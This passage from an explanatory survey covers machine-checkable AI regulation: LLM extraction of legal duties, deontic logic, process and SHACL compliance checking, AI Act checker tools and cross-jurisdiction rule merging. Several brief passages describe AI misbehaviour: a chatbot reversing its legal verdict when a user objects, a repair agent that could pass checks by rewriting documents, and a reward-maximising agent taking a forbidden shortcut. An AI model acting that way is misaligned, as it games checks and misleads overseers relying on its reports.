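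The 55% is the more important figure for compliance, because a lawyer can correct a bad rule after reading it but may never notice that a rule is missing. The pipeline found 11 of the 20 clauses that people had identified in the AI Act. The sample is small, with a margin of error of 20 percentage points either way, but missing nine duties out of 20 would be a serious fault.

The field scores are harder to reconcile with Datla and colleagues' conclusion that the rules "closely match strong human baselines". For fields such as the actor, a record scored 1 if it shared at least one item with the human version. For most other fields, a language model rated the similarity from 0 to 1. The average was between 0.24 and 0.30. If missed clauses counted as zero, as the paper's description suggests, the average for the AI Act clauses that the pipeline did find would be about 0.44, which is still not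 a close match.

They also did not score one person's version against another's on the same scale. The human reviewers often disagreed too, with agreement of only 0.63 for actors and 0.64 for hazards, on scales where 1 is perfect. Two lawyers working separately might therefore score well below 1 on the similarity scale. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether 0.24 reflects poor extraction, the normal variety of human interpretation or a strict scoring method.

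A further test compared two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. Judging and repair raised field similarity from 0.25 to 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.36 to 0.39 for GPT-5-mini, so the choice of model mattered more than judging and repair. The repairs also reduced the share of clauses found with GPT-4o-mini from 89% to 80%, although Datla and colleagues write that this share improved for both models. With GPT-5-mini, removing duplicates reduced the share from 94% to 89%, which suggests that some of the merged rules were not duplicates.

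Much stronger models are now available and would probably fill in the fields better. A better model might recognise that "may" gives a permission, but the schema would still have no field to record it. The same is true of exact deadlines, which Datla and colleagues say their compact format might not capture. They also list qualifications that the pipeline dropped or softened, exceptions within exceptions, and duties assigned to the wrong party because the relevant words were in another section.

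The pipeline processed the AI Act articles in about an hour for $3.50, whereas experienced human annotators would need an estimated four to seven hours. This makes it useful for producing a first draft that a lawyer checks against the full text, including the passages for which it produced no rule.

Datla and colleagues also tested three of the HIPAA rules as filters on an AI assistant's answers. Violations fell from 34% to 5% across 60 prompts, many of which disguised a forbidden request. This is a good result for rules that can be checked from outputs, but it is less relevant to the AI Act because the pipeline found no such rules in Articles 8 to 15.

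### The Bologna study of three EU laws

Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at the University of Bologna, got much better scores on the AI Act. In *Lost in EU Regulation?*, they extracted duties from the Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Earlier programs had often relied on fixed grammatical patterns, which could fail on laws written in a different style. The team instead gave instructions and examples to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that anyone can download, without training it further.

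The pipeline first collects sentences with words such as "shall", "must" and "have to". The model then sorts these into types, including obligations, prohibitions, definitions and other constitutive statements. This step matters because not every "shall" creates a duty. The model classed 634 of the 729 sentences collected from the AI Act as obligations or prohibitions.

Next, the model divides each duty into its parts, such as who must act, what they must do and under what conditions. It also has to label each part as coming from the sentence itself, the surrounding text, a cited provision or the model's own background knowledge. This is a useful safeguard because a lawyer can start by checking the parts that came from background knowledge. The last step links the duties and actors in a searchable graph.

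Legal experts reviewed random samples of 30 sentences from each law. They judged the model's sorting correct in 84% of cases overall. The results for the parts of a duty varied more:

| Share judged correct | AI Act | Digital Services Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Over 99% | 95% | 74% |
| What they must do | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| Standards, times or methods | 89% | 74% | 61% |
| Conditions | 89% | 74% | 45% |

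Dal Pont and colleagues designed their instructions mainly for the AI Act and took most of the examples from it, so the better results for the AI Act do not show that it is easier to encode. The results for the other two laws are a better guide to how the method would perform on an unfamiliar text, such as a new state law.

The 45% for conditions in the GDPR mostly reflects disagreement between the experts rather than failure by the model. Two experts reviewed each sentence, and an answer counted as correct only if both accepted it. For these conditions, they gave the same verdict in only 48% of cases, both accepting the model's answer in 45% and both rejecting it in about 3%. Dal Pont and colleagues suggest that their definition of a condition was too broad. As with the Australian coders, people need to agree on what belongs in each field before they can measure how well a person or model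 fills it.

Experts can also accept a wrong answer. The duty in Article 14 to make oversight measures "commensurate with the risks" does not name the party responsible. Dal Pont and colleagues suggest that it is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. But Article 16 makes providers responsible for ensuring that their systems meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The pipeline gives the model the article containing the sentence and any provisions that the paragraph cites, so the model could easily miss a general rule two articles later.

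The pipeline also leaves out parts of the law that a checker would need. "May" is not among its search words, so it would miss the Commission's power to designate AI models as presenting systemic risk. It has no separate fields for deadlines or for the difference between "and" and "or", and it ignores duties that arise from a breach. The experts checked only what the pipeline had extracted, so the study does not show how many duties the pipeline missed. Missed duties were the main weakness of Policy-to-Tests on the AI Act.

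On the AI Act, the Bologna experts approved about nine in ten of the extracted parts, while the field similarity in Policy-to-Tests was only 0.24. The Bologna team used a larger model, but the two studies also measured different things. The Bologna experts saw the model's answer and decided whether it was acceptable, whereas Datla and colleagues compared the model's answer with one that people had written separately. An answer can easily pass the first test and fail the second, because there are often several acceptable ways to describe the same duty. The Australian coders would probably also have approved many of each other's rules, even though almost none of them matched.

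Neither measure is enough by itself. Expert approval can overstate quality, because a reviewer who sees a plausible answer may not think of a better one. Harmless differences in wording lower the similarity, so that measure can understate quality.

### From filled fields to working rules

Neither pipeline produces rules in defeasible deontic logic. To get from the record for section 4(1) to working rules, a person or a model would have to write something like this:

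```
r1: large, release                ⇒O   publish_before
r2: large, release, delay_agreed  ⇒P  ¬publish_before

r2 > r1
```

This takes several decisions that the record does not settle. Someone has to turn the exception into a permission that outranks the duty, and mark "delay_agreed" as a fact that only the Office can supply. The sentence also does not state when a developer with an agreed delay must finally publish. Either the Office sets a new date, which would need its own rule, or the duty disappears.

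Suppose a model wrote r2 as an obligation (⇒O) by mistake. The rules would look almost the same as the correct ones, so a text comparison would give them a high score. But they would forbid a developer with an agreed delay from publishing on time. A simple test case would reveal the error. If the Office agrees to a delay and the developer publishes before release anyway, the faulty rules would wrongly report a breach.

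Running cases is therefore a better way to compare two encodings than counting matching words. Differences in wording do not matter for cases where both encodings give the same result. When the results differ, a lawyer can see from the case where the two interpretations diverge. For example, the two Australian versions of the rental right give different results for a literary work with no record of whether it is a computer program.

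A language model can suggest many such cases, which would reduce the largest cost in Cristani and colleagues' estimate. But a lawyer should work out the expected results from the legal text before seeing the model's rules or answers. If the same model writes both the rules and the expected results, it may misread a clause the same way both times, and the faulty rules will pass the test.

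## Checking a developer or system against the rules

Test cases show whether rules give the right answers on invented facts. To check a real developer, a program also needs facts about what the developer did, and it must be able to give answers other than "compliant" and "non-compliant".

Section 4(1) of the imaginary State X Act requires a large developer to publish its safety framework before releasing a new model, unless the Office agrees to a delay. Suppose the Act also lets a late developer repair the breach by publishing within 30 days of release. Five developers released models on May 1, and on July 1 a program checks whether they complied.

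| Developer | Facts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Large; published on April 20 | Met |
| B | Large; has not published; the Office did not agree to a delay | Breached |
| C | Large; published on May 20; the Office did not agree to a delay | Breached but repaired |
| D | Below the size threshold; has not published | Not applicable |
| E | Large; has not published; nobody has asked the Office about a delay | Undetermined |

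After collecting the facts, the program determines which norms are in force for each developer, based on the law's dates, the definition of "large developer", the event that triggers the duty, and any exceptions. The check of Developer D ends at this step. For the others, the program compares the publication date with the release date and, if the developer was late, with the deadline for repair. The verdict also depends on the day of the check. On May 10, for example, Developer C was in breach but still had time to repair it.

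With defeasible rules alone, the program would report a breach for Developer E, because nothing proves that the Office agreed to a delay and so the exception would not apply. A checker can avoid this by marking each fact as true, false or unknown, then running the rules once with the unknown fact set to true and once with it set to false. If the verdicts differ, the checker reports "undetermined" and names the missing fact. If they match, nobody needs to find out the missing fact. For example, Developer A published on time, so whether the Office agreed to a delay does not affect its verdict.

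### Comparing a process or a log with the rules

A company can also check its procedures before anyone follows them. It draws a process model, a chart in which some tasks follow one another, some run in parallel and some are alternatives. One complete route through the chart is called a trace. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, described a program called Regorous that compares such charts with rules in a defeasible deontic logic. People first attach to each task the facts that it makes true. The program then takes one trace at a time and does the following at each task:

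1. It adds the task's facts to the earlier ones. If two conflict, the newer fact replaces the older.
2. It runs the rules to find which obligations these facts trigger.
3. It adds any obligations still open from earlier tasks.
4. It marks each obligation as fulfilled, violated or pending, and checks whether the company has made up for any violation.

Suppose a developer's chart lets the legal team publish the framework while the engineers release the model, and neither team waits for the other. The process then has two traces, or possible orders of events. The developer meets section 4(1) if the lawyers finish first and breaches it if the engineers do. The process is therefore "partially compliant", meaning that at least one trace complies, but not "fully compliant", which requires every trace to comply. The developer can fix this by making the release wait for publication.

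The program also needs a rule for whether an act counts if it happens before the duty arises. A framework published in April can satisfy a duty that arises from a release in May, but a company cannot acknowledge a complaint before receiving it.

In 2012 Governatori tested Regorous on the complaint-handling section of an Australian telecommunications code, a few months before the code took effect. The section became 176 rules. The partner company had no formal process models, so the researchers drew them with its staff. Regorous found several places where the existing processes would break the code, including some that the company's analysts had not noticed. The largest model had 41 tasks and took about 40 seconds to check. The trial shows that the method can find real problems, but not how many the program missed, because there was no independent list of breaches to compare against.

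Regorous counts a trace as compliant if the company has compensated for all its violations, so it would give Developers A and C the same result. The paper uses "weakly compliant" in one passage to mean that the company has compensated for every violation, and in another to mean that at least one trace complies.

The same program can audit past conduct by replaying a log of events instead of the charted tasks. An audit is much easier to compute because a developer's actual history is a single sequence of events.

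### Why checking every path is hard

A process in which ten tasks run in parallel has 3,628,800 possible orders. One with 30 yes-or-no decisions in a row has more than a billion routes. The largest telecommunications model had 12 decision points, which allow at most 6,144 combinations of choices, ignoring loops.

*Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard*, by Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen, proves that even for charts without loops, deciding whether at least one trace complies is NP-complete, and deciding whether every trace complies is coNP-complete. A program can quickly test any one trace, but no known method, including those that avoid listing all the routes, always answers either question for the whole chart in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

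A single rule can cause this difficulty. Suppose a release process contains 30 yes-or-no decisions, and a rule at the end requires at least one of many packages of safeguards, such as external testing with closed weights, or a security review with no public access. The process is fully compliant only if every combination of decisions includes a complete package. Testing whether a formula of this kind is always true is coNP-complete.

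Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest (2020), in *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation*, found restrictions that make full compliance checkable in polynomial time:

- The process has no loops. If a developer may retrain and retest a model any number of times, the chart has infinitely many traces.
- Its parts nest properly, so a block of parallel or alternative tasks that starts inside another block also ends inside it.
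- The trigger, requirement and deadline of each obligation are single atoms or their negations. "Publish" qualifies, but "publish or file with the Office" does not. A coder can sometimes get around this by attaching one atom, such as "disclosed", to both tasks.

Their method searches for a breach. It treats the chart as a tree, with tasks as the leaves and blocks of tasks as the branches. For each block, it checks whether some route through it could contribute to a breach, then combines these results up the tree without listing the routes. It can check obligations one at a time, because a process is fully compliant if no trace breaches any of them. Partial compliance is harder to check this way, because a single trace has to satisfy all the obligations.

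The method assumes the requirement is unmet at the start and every deadline has passed by the end. It therefore leaves no obligation pending and treats an act that no task performs as a failure to act. This suits a chart of planned tasks better than an incomplete log.

Many real processes still meet the restrictions. Of 604 process models from the software company SAP, 406 had the required structure, and researchers could convert another 78. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and colleagues add in *Efficient Full Compliance Checking of Concurrent Components for Business Process Models* that real models are usually small enough for a program to try every route. An AI agent that chooses its own next step is different, because nobody can chart all its actions in advance.

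### Validating records with SHACL

For many duties, the contents of a record matter more than the order of events. SHACL, a language for testing whether data has a required form, suits these duties. The data consists of short statements such as "Luca has age 13". A SHACL "shape" specifies what every item of a certain type must have, and a validator lists the items that fail.

*Compliance checking in reified I/O logic via SHACL* (Robaldo and Adebayo, 2021) uses SHACL to run a form of input/output logic, which pairs conditions with duties. "Reified" means that the logic treats events and norms as things with properties. For example, a particular use of a person's data can be lawful or unlawful, and a court may have ruled on it.

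Their example comes from the GDPR, which requires any processing of personal data to be lawful. Constitutive rules become SHACL rules, which add new facts to the data, and the obligation becomes a shape. In simplified form:

```
Rule 1   the child is below the national age of consent    →  the age exception applies
Rule 2   the child consents, and no age exception applies  →  the processing is lawful
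Rule 3   the child is below the national age of consent,
         and a parent consents                             →  the processing is lawful

Shape    every processing has the value "lawful"
```

Three 13-year-olds live in countries with different ages of consent, which Robaldo and Adebayo assume for the example:

| Child | Age of consent | Who consented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans | 16 (Germany) | His parent | Lawful, by rule 3 |
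| Pedro | 13 (Spain) | Pedro | Lawful, by rule 2 |
| Luca | 14 (Italy) | Luca | The validator reports a breach |

The program must run rule 1 before rule 2. Otherwise, it would find no exception for Luca and treat his consent as enough. The logical formula for rule 2 requires consent from the person whose data it is, but the published SHACL version does not check who gave it. The program could therefore classify the use of Pedro's data as lawful based on a stranger's consent, unless another part of the system rejected the record.

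Two more rules cover the duty to communicate clearly. A communication counts as clear unless a court has rejected it. Two courts disagree about a message to Hans, so the program reports a breach. It could reach the opposite result if it ranked the courts and the higher one had accepted the message. The program treats processing as unlawful when there is no record of consent, but it treats a communication as clear when there is no record of a court ruling.

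### Missing, stale and untrue facts

A correct rule can give a wrong verdict if the facts are wrong. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, set three requirements for the information that a checker receives:

| Requirement | Meaning | How a check of State X developers could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | It covers everything relevant to compliance | The records omit one of the developer's releases |
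| Concurrent | It reflects the system's current state | The records describe the model before its latest update |
| Attestable | Someone can verify information from untrusted sources | A supplier gives a false account of its training data |

Marino and Lane worry most about false "compliant" verdicts, because these verdicts leave a problem in place until it causes harm or a penalty. Attestation is the hardest requirement to meet. An auditor may have to verify a claim about data or a model that the owner keeps confidential, and researchers have not yet solved this problem in general.

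*Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the AI Act's requirements with two kinds of evidence: controls, such as procedures and documents, and tests of how a system behaves. Each can concern the data, the model, the development process or the final product. The paper counts checking that a person can take over the system at any time as a control. But a written procedure shows only that the developer planned for an override. An auditor would need a trial to find out whether an operator can stop the system in time.

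Despite these difficulties, Marino and Lane argue that developers will eventually have to automate compliance completely. An AI system can contain dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, and its developers may change it constantly, so an assessment done by people may be out of date by the time it is finished. Compliance is also expensive, at up to 17% of a system's total cost under the AI Act, according to one estimate they cite. They propose a program called the Inspector, which finds breaches, and another called the Mechanic, which repairs them by filtering data, retraining models or changing documents. The two would take turns until the Inspector found no more breaches. An auditor or regulator could also run the Inspector as an outside check.

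The argument for automating checks is strong for things that change quickly and that software can measure. A yearly human audit could easily miss a logging failure that lasted a week. The argument is weaker for questions such as whether human oversight is "commensurate with the risks", and Marino and Lane accept that real grey areas would threaten their approach. If the Inspector in the repair loop reads only documents, the Mechanic could also pass its checks by rewriting the description of a system without improving the system.

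The proposal is a blueprint with no results yet. Its benchmark would test a Mechanic by having a reliable Inspector judge the repairs, which assumes researchers have already solved half of the problem. An Inspector would still be useful without a Mechanic because it could alert people, who would then decide what to do.

### Twelve checkers for the EU AI Act

The tools that companies can use today are much simpler. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, September 2026) covers 12 of them. The researchers found 45 tools through search engines and other sites, and kept popular, publicly available ones that carried out an assessment and used the final text of the Act. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two analysed technical material such as model documentation. One questionnaire drew an estimated 344,000 visits in May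 2026.

Most of the tools could help users classify a system, but far fewer covered the duties that follow from the classification:

| Provisions of the AI Act | Tools that covered them, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices and high-risk classification (Articles 5 and 6) | 10 each |
| Telling people about AI, and classifying models with systemic risk (Articles 50 and 51) | 9 each |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers (Articles 53 and 55) | 7 and 6 |
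| Requirements for high-risk systems, such as data quality and human oversight (Articles 9 to 15) | 4 or 5 each |
| Fundamental-rights assessments and registration (Articles 27 and 49) | 3 each |

Users can report in a questionnaire whether their system screens job applicants, but a few answers cannot establish whether its training data is good enough. None of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covered Articles 9 to 15. Coverage can also overstate what a tool checks, since a chatbot can mention an article without assessing compliance with it.

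The researchers then ran six scenarios through the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. The scenarios ranged from emotion recognition at work, which the Act prohibits, to an email spam filter. Only four of the eight tools identified the user's legal role, such as provider or deployer, although the user's duties depend on it. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a word that signals uncertainty, such as "may". Some of this caution is appropriate, but the reports often didn't identify which missing fact would settle the question. This figure is rough, because the detector only checks for certain words and one tool's reports averaged three sentences.

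Tao and colleagues give no accuracy score because they did not establish a correct legal answer for every case, but they did find individual errors. One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban concerns law enforcement. A chatbot running on GPT-4o classified a system as prohibited, but when running on GPT-5 it correctly classified the same system as high-risk. In another conversation, a chatbot correctly changed its verdict from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected, but a developer could object in the same way to get a more lenient answer. These examples show that verdicts can be inconsistent, but they don't establish how often this happens.

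None of the 12 tools checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent before giving a verdict. A checker can also use an outdated version of the law. Even the study's summary of the Act gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most remaining obligations, although the EU had postponed the high-risk duties in July.

### Checks that run alongside the system

Two recent designs collect evidence while an AI system is working, so they rely less on a user's description of it. In *Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (Sharma and Kunkel, 2026), people write and approve a structured record of each obligation, and a program turns these records into SHACL shapes. The AI system produces its own set of linked records for every decision, and a validator checks them against the shapes. Users can combine blocks of obligations into profiles, such as one for the EU and one for the United States,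 without changing the AI system.

Sharma and Kunkel tested the design on a system that allocates computing time to research groups. One shape compares two groups' hours by dividing the difference by the larger amount. If one group gets 100 hours and the other 60, the disparity is 40%, and the validator reports a breach of any threshold below that. The researchers wrote their own test cases, and in 24 runs the validator found the faults they had planted. Typical checks took 15 to 62 milliseconds, and the slowest took 270, although the paper's summary gives an upper limit of about 100.

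The tests show that the design runs, but not that its profiles reflect EU or US law. The AI system also supplies the evidence about itself, so a false record in the right format would pass. Sharma and Kunkel warn of another silent failure. If a shape applies to records labelled "decision" but the system labels them "allocation", the validator has nothing to test and reports no breach. A checker should report such a case as undetermined.

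*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a design for AI agents in which software can stop an action before it happens. People write each constraint with its source, the condition to test, when to test it and how to respond. The software checks constraints before, during and after an action, and can pass a decision to a person. Hard constraints block the action, while soft ones may only log it or slow the agent down.

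Besanson explains why a penalty in the agent's scoring system would not be enough. Suppose a forbidden shortcut earns 100 points if it causes no violation and loses 9,900 points if it does. If the probability of a violation is *p*, the expected score is 100(1 − *p*) − 9,900*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below 1%. An agent that maximises its expected score would therefore take the shortcut if the risk was small enough.

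In 50 simulated runs of a purchasing task, SARC allowed no violations of hard constraints when its tests were exact. This is expected of software that blocks every action it correctly recognises as forbidden. Violations increased when Besanson made the tests or the blocking unreliable. SARC also reduced breaches of a soft limit by 89.5% compared with a simpler rule-checking system. Besanson attributes this to slowing the agent down after a breach, which other designs could do too.

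SARC records each action and the constraints the software tested. An auditor can compare this record with the written constraints without access to the AI model. The time this takes is proportional to the number of actions multiplied by the number of constraints. The comparison cannot reveal a mistake in the constraints themselves, such as a spending limit of $20,000 where the rule sets $2,000.

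## Comparing and merging rules from different instruments

A frontier AI developer could check its compliance with each applicable law, standard and code separately. But many of its duties would overlap, so it would also want to know when one action satisfies several of them. To find out, someone has to align the instruments' terms, work out whom each rule binds and when, classify how each pair of rules is related, and decide whether to merge the two rules or keep them separate.

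Two imaginary statutes can illustrate these steps:

- State X: A large developer shall publish its safety framework before it releases a new model, unless the Office agrees to a delay.
- State Z: A major developer shall publish its safety policy within 30 days after it deploys a new model.

### Aligning terms, bearers and triggers

The coder starts with the definitions, to find out whether a "safety framework" is the same document as a "safety policy" and whether "release" is the same event as "deploy". Long instruments require many comparisons. Three laws with 20 definitions each contain 1,200 pairs of definitions from different laws. *Comparing and Analyzing Definitions in Multi-Jurisdictions* (Ghanavati and Breaux, 2015) presents a method that reduces the number of comparisons and tracks definitions that depend on one another. For example, if two laws define a large developer as one that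 has trained a "frontier model" but define "frontier model" differently, their definitions of a large developer also differ.

A broader definition can make a law stricter or more lenient. If State X broadens "large developer", more companies have to publish, but if it broadens "trade secret", those companies can redact more. The coder therefore needs to record where each term appears, as well as how the definitions differ.

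Even if the documents and events match, the bearers may differ, because "large" could mean more than 10²⁶ operations of training computation in State X, while "major" means more than 10²⁵ in State Z. A developer whose largest model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations would then be bound only by State Z's statute, and a coder who treated "large" and "major" as synonyms would wrongly give it a duty under State X's law. Real laws also differ in this way. California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times that of the EU AI Act.

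### How two norms can be related

Many published mappings show only that two provisions are related. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, point out that a reader cannot tell from such a mapping whether the provisions are equivalent, overlap, or depend on each other. Their guide, which NIST published for cybersecurity and privacy documents, offers several methods that are more informative. One uses five relations from set theory. Comparing legal norms requires a sixth, "conflicting", which resembles the relation "contrary" in another of the guide's methods.

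| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Norm A | Norm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | They have the same content | Publish the framework | Make the framework public |
| Narrower | B contains everything in A and more | Publish the framework | Publish the framework and the test results |
| Broader | A contains everything in B and more | Publish the framework and the test results | Publish the framework |
| Overlapping | Each contains something the other lacks | Publish the framework and train staff | Publish the framework and appoint a safety officer |
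| Unrelated | They share no content | Publish the framework | Protect whistleblowers |
| Conflicting | Nobody can comply with both | Publish all test results | Keep test results about weapons secret |

In the NIST method, the person making the mapping also records whether the relation concerns the provisions' wording, their meaning, or the results of carrying them out. For example, NIST's cybersecurity framework has a provision on credentials for "authorized devices, users and processes", and the matching provision in its privacy framework covers "authorized individuals, processes, and devices". The two overlap in wording, but they are equal in meaning if "users" and "individuals" refer to the same people. For compliance, similar wording is the weakest of the three grounds, because changing one word, "shall" to "may", removes the duty.

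"Overlapping" is the least informative relation. Two norms could both require developers to publish test results but conflict over the results about weapons. Under the five set relations alone, these norms would count as overlapping, so a legal mapping should flag conflicts separately.

Scarfone and colleagues accept that people have to interpret prose provisions, both when making a mapping and when using it. They advise mappers to document the intended users and purpose first, then have other experts review a sample. This advice suits AI policy well, because a mapping made to help staff find related provisions could mislead a lawyer who later treats it as evidence that meeting one law also satisfies another.

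### When one norm is at least as strict as another

A broader norm is not always a stricter one. A provision with an exception contains more than the same provision without it, but demands less. A more useful test for compliance looks at conduct:

```
Norm A is at least as strict as norm B if,
in every case where B applies,
whoever complies with A also complies with B.
```

A developer cannot breach a norm that does not apply to it, so it counts as complying with that norm. This affects the comparison of the two statutes:

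| Developer | Complies with State X's law? | Complies with State Z's law? |
|---|---|---|
| Used 2 × 10²⁶ operations; publishes before release | Yes | Yes |
| Used 5 × 10²⁵ operations; never publishes | Yes, because the law does not apply | No |
| Used 2 × 10²⁶ operations; has an agreed delay and publishes 60 days after release | Yes | No |
| Used 2 × 10²⁶ operations; has no agreed delay and publishes 10 days after release | No | Yes |

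The middle two developers comply with State X's law but breach State Z's, even though State X's earlier deadline makes its law look stricter. The last developer complies with State Z's law but breaches State X's, so neither law is at least as strict as the other. A crosswalk could still include a limited but useful entry saying that, for developers above 10²⁶ operations with no agreed delay, complying with State X's law is enough for both.

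A strictest common rule allows only the conduct that complies with both norms. In set notation, if C(A) and C(B) are the sets of conduct that comply with norms A and B, the common rule allows C(A) ∩ C(B), the conduct in both sets. Rules about how long a company must keep its safety records show the possible results:

| State X | State Z | Strictest common rule |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 years | At least 7 years | At least 7 years |
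| At least 5 years | At most 7 years | Between 5 and 7 years |
| At least 7 years | At most 5 years | None, because the duties conflict |

In the top row, State Z's rule is at least as strict as State X's and can serve as the common rule. In the middle row, neither rule is enough by itself, so the coder has to write a new one.

### Requirements water marking

Gordon and Breaux (2013), in *A cross-domain empirical study and legal evaluation*, applied a method called requirements water marking to US privacy law. Analysts align the requirements of several jurisdictions and reduce them to a single standard of care. Gordon (2013), in *The regulatory world and the machine*, compares the strictest standard to a "high water mark". The method links the merged requirements to the original legal texts, so a lawyer can check where each requirement came from.

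Gordon and Breaux tried the method on two groups of laws. The first group was data breach notification laws from eight jurisdictions, which require companies to tell people when their personal data has leaked. Merging these laws reduced the number of requirements by 76%. Merging laws on keeping medical records from four jurisdictions reduced the number by only 15%.

Part of this gap comes from the number of laws. If eight laws of ten requirements each were identical, merging would cut 80 requirements to ten, a reduction of 87.5%. With four identical laws, the reduction would be 75%. If the laws in each group were roughly equal in length, the breach notification laws came close to their maximum reduction and the medical record laws fell far short of theirs. Merging therefore removes the largest share of requirements when legislatures have already written similar laws. The Californian, New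 York and Illinois AI safety laws are promising candidates, but three identical laws would allow a reduction of only two-thirds. Adding the EU AI Act, which has a different structure, would probably make the percentage reduction smaller.

The percentages measure how many requirements a company has to track, not whether the merged requirements preserve the meaning of the originals. Gordon and Breaux also surveyed experts in information technology law to put their results in the context of legal practice. Their method shows the company trade-offs and possible conflicts, but the company still has to resolve them.

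### When a strictest common rule fails

If two duties conflict, no strictest common rule exists. Within one legal system, a superiority relation may settle which duty prevails, but State X cannot rank its own statute above State Z's. For private disputes with links to several countries, courts use "conflict of laws" rules. Markovich, in *On the Formal Structure of Rules in Conflict of Laws*, describes these as metarules because they settle a case indirectly, by determining which country's rules apply. They help with a contract between two companies, but less with AI safety statutes, because two regulators can each apply their own law to the same developer.

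Sometimes two measures cannot be ranked by strictness. Suppose State X requires a yearly audit by an independent firm, and State Z requires the developer to test each model for dangerous capabilities before release. A developer can do both, but neither measure replaces the other, so the merged rule must include both. Vague standards are even harder to compare. If State X requires "reasonable" safeguards and State Z requires "appropriate" ones, nobody can tell whether either standard is stricter until regulators or courts have applied both terms. A coder should record the comparison as undetermined instead of picking the word that sounds stricter.

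Merging can also remove permissions. If State X expressly allows developers to redact trade secrets and State Z requires full publication, the strictest common rule is full publication. A developer that operates in both states might accept this to save effort, although a published trade secret cannot become secret again. For a developer that operates only in State X, the merged rule adds a duty that the law does not impose on it, and a checker built on that rule would report a breach when the developer lawfully redacted a trade secret.

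A merged rule can omit the power of State X's Office to agree to a delay in the same way. If the merged rule is "publish before release", the checker doesn't check whether the Office has agreed to a delay. The merged rule also leaves out which regulator can act and what penalty applies. A developer that publishes ten days after release breaks the merged rule, but the only law it has broken is State X's.

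It is safer to treat the strictest common rule as a company's own target and store it separately from the law. The original norms stay in the database with their own bearers, exceptions, dates and authorities, and the target links to each of them. A report can then show that a developer missed its target and breached State X's law but complied with State Z's. If either legislature amends its statute, the coder can follow the link and check whether the target is still strict enough. Merging the legal norms makes sense only when their content, bearers, exceptions, dates and authorities all match, or when complying with one legally counts as complying with the other.

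### Detecting conflicts between legal systems

A program can look for conflicts by running the same events through two encoded legal systems. Li, Balke and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Conflicts in Legal Systems*, used answer set programming for this. Their method has four steps:

1. A coder writes rules for each system. Some rules determine what an event counts as in law, such as whether signing a paper makes a contract. Others determine how the event changes the legal state, which includes permissions, powers, obligations and sums owed.
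2. The user enters a sequence of events.
3. The program works out the legal state after each event in both systems. If one system does not recognise an event, the program inserts an empty event there, so that the two sequences stay in step.
4. The program reports a conflict if a statement that both systems use is true in one and false in the other at the same step.

One example is a contract between a British software seller and an Italian buyer. The buyer must pay €1,000 by a deadline or face a €10,000 penalty.

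| Event | Compensation in the British encoding | Compensation in the Italian encoding |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer pays only €500 by the deadline | None yet | None yet |
| The seller demands the penalty | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| The seller's actual loss is set at €5,000 | €10,000; event not recognised | €10,000 |
| A judge reduces the penalty | €10,000; event not recognised | €5,000 |

The last event produces two conflicts, because "compensation is €10,000" is true only in the British encoding and "compensation is €5,000" is true only in the Italian one. Article 1384 of the Italian Civil Code lets a judge reduce an excessive penalty. The user enters this reduction as an event, so the program doesn't predict whether a judge will make it. Companies that discover the difference before signing could specify in the contract where claims will be decided.

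However, the encoding of British law is doubtful. English courts have long refused to enforce clauses they regard as penalties, and a charge of €10,000 for failing to pay €1,000 would probably count as one. The difference may instead be that an Italian judge would reduce the penalty, while an English judge would refuse to enforce it.

The program also flags conflicts that are not the kind that matters most to a developer. In the software example, the two systems disagree only about a sum of money, and nobody has to break one law to obey the other. Li, Balke and colleagues, in *Legal Conflict Detection in Interacting Legal Systems*, therefore distinguish two kinds of conflict. In a weak conflict, one system permits an action that the other prohibits, so a company can comply with both by not acting. In a strong conflict, one system requires an action that the other prohibits, so the company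 will breach one of them whatever it does.

The detection code treats an action as prohibited when a system recognises it but has no active permission for it. This suits a law that bans everything it does not allow. Most AI laws instead allow everything they do not ban, so the code could report a strong conflict between one statute that requires publication and another whose encoding mentions publication without expressly permitting it.

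In another example, Facebook's Irish subsidiary shares data with the US National Security Agency. The sharing counts as "data export" under EU privacy law, which requires adequate protection, and as "data collection" under US surveillance law, which requires companies to cooperate. Li and colleagues told the program to assume that the agency could not guarantee adequate protection, and it reported a conflict. But Ireland's data protection authority had recently ruled that the company was not breaking EU law. The result depended on whether the protection was "adequate", a term that a checker should leave for humans to decide.

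The program can also generate every possible sequence of the encoded events and show that none produces a conflict. This would be valuable before a company enters a new market. But Li and colleagues assume that someone has already aligned the two systems, so each concept has the same name in both. Without that step, the program would miss conflicts between differently worded rules. The solver in Policy-to-Tests can also miss such conflicts.

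### PASTA's common layout

Recent tools use language models to avoid this manual alignment. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) presents one that checks a description of an AI system against five policies: the EU AI Act, the GDPR, California's consumer privacy law, Colorado's AI law and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

Its "policy normalization" step standardises only the layout. A language model divides each policy into its smallest numbered paragraphs and puts them in a table, labelled with the policy's name, article number and paragraph number. The same program can then process both the EU Act, which divides articles into "subparagraphs", and the Canadian text, which divides sections into "paragraphs". Users can also add a new policy without changing the program. But the table has no separate columns for the bearer, the condition, the exception or whether a paragraph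 requires or permits something.

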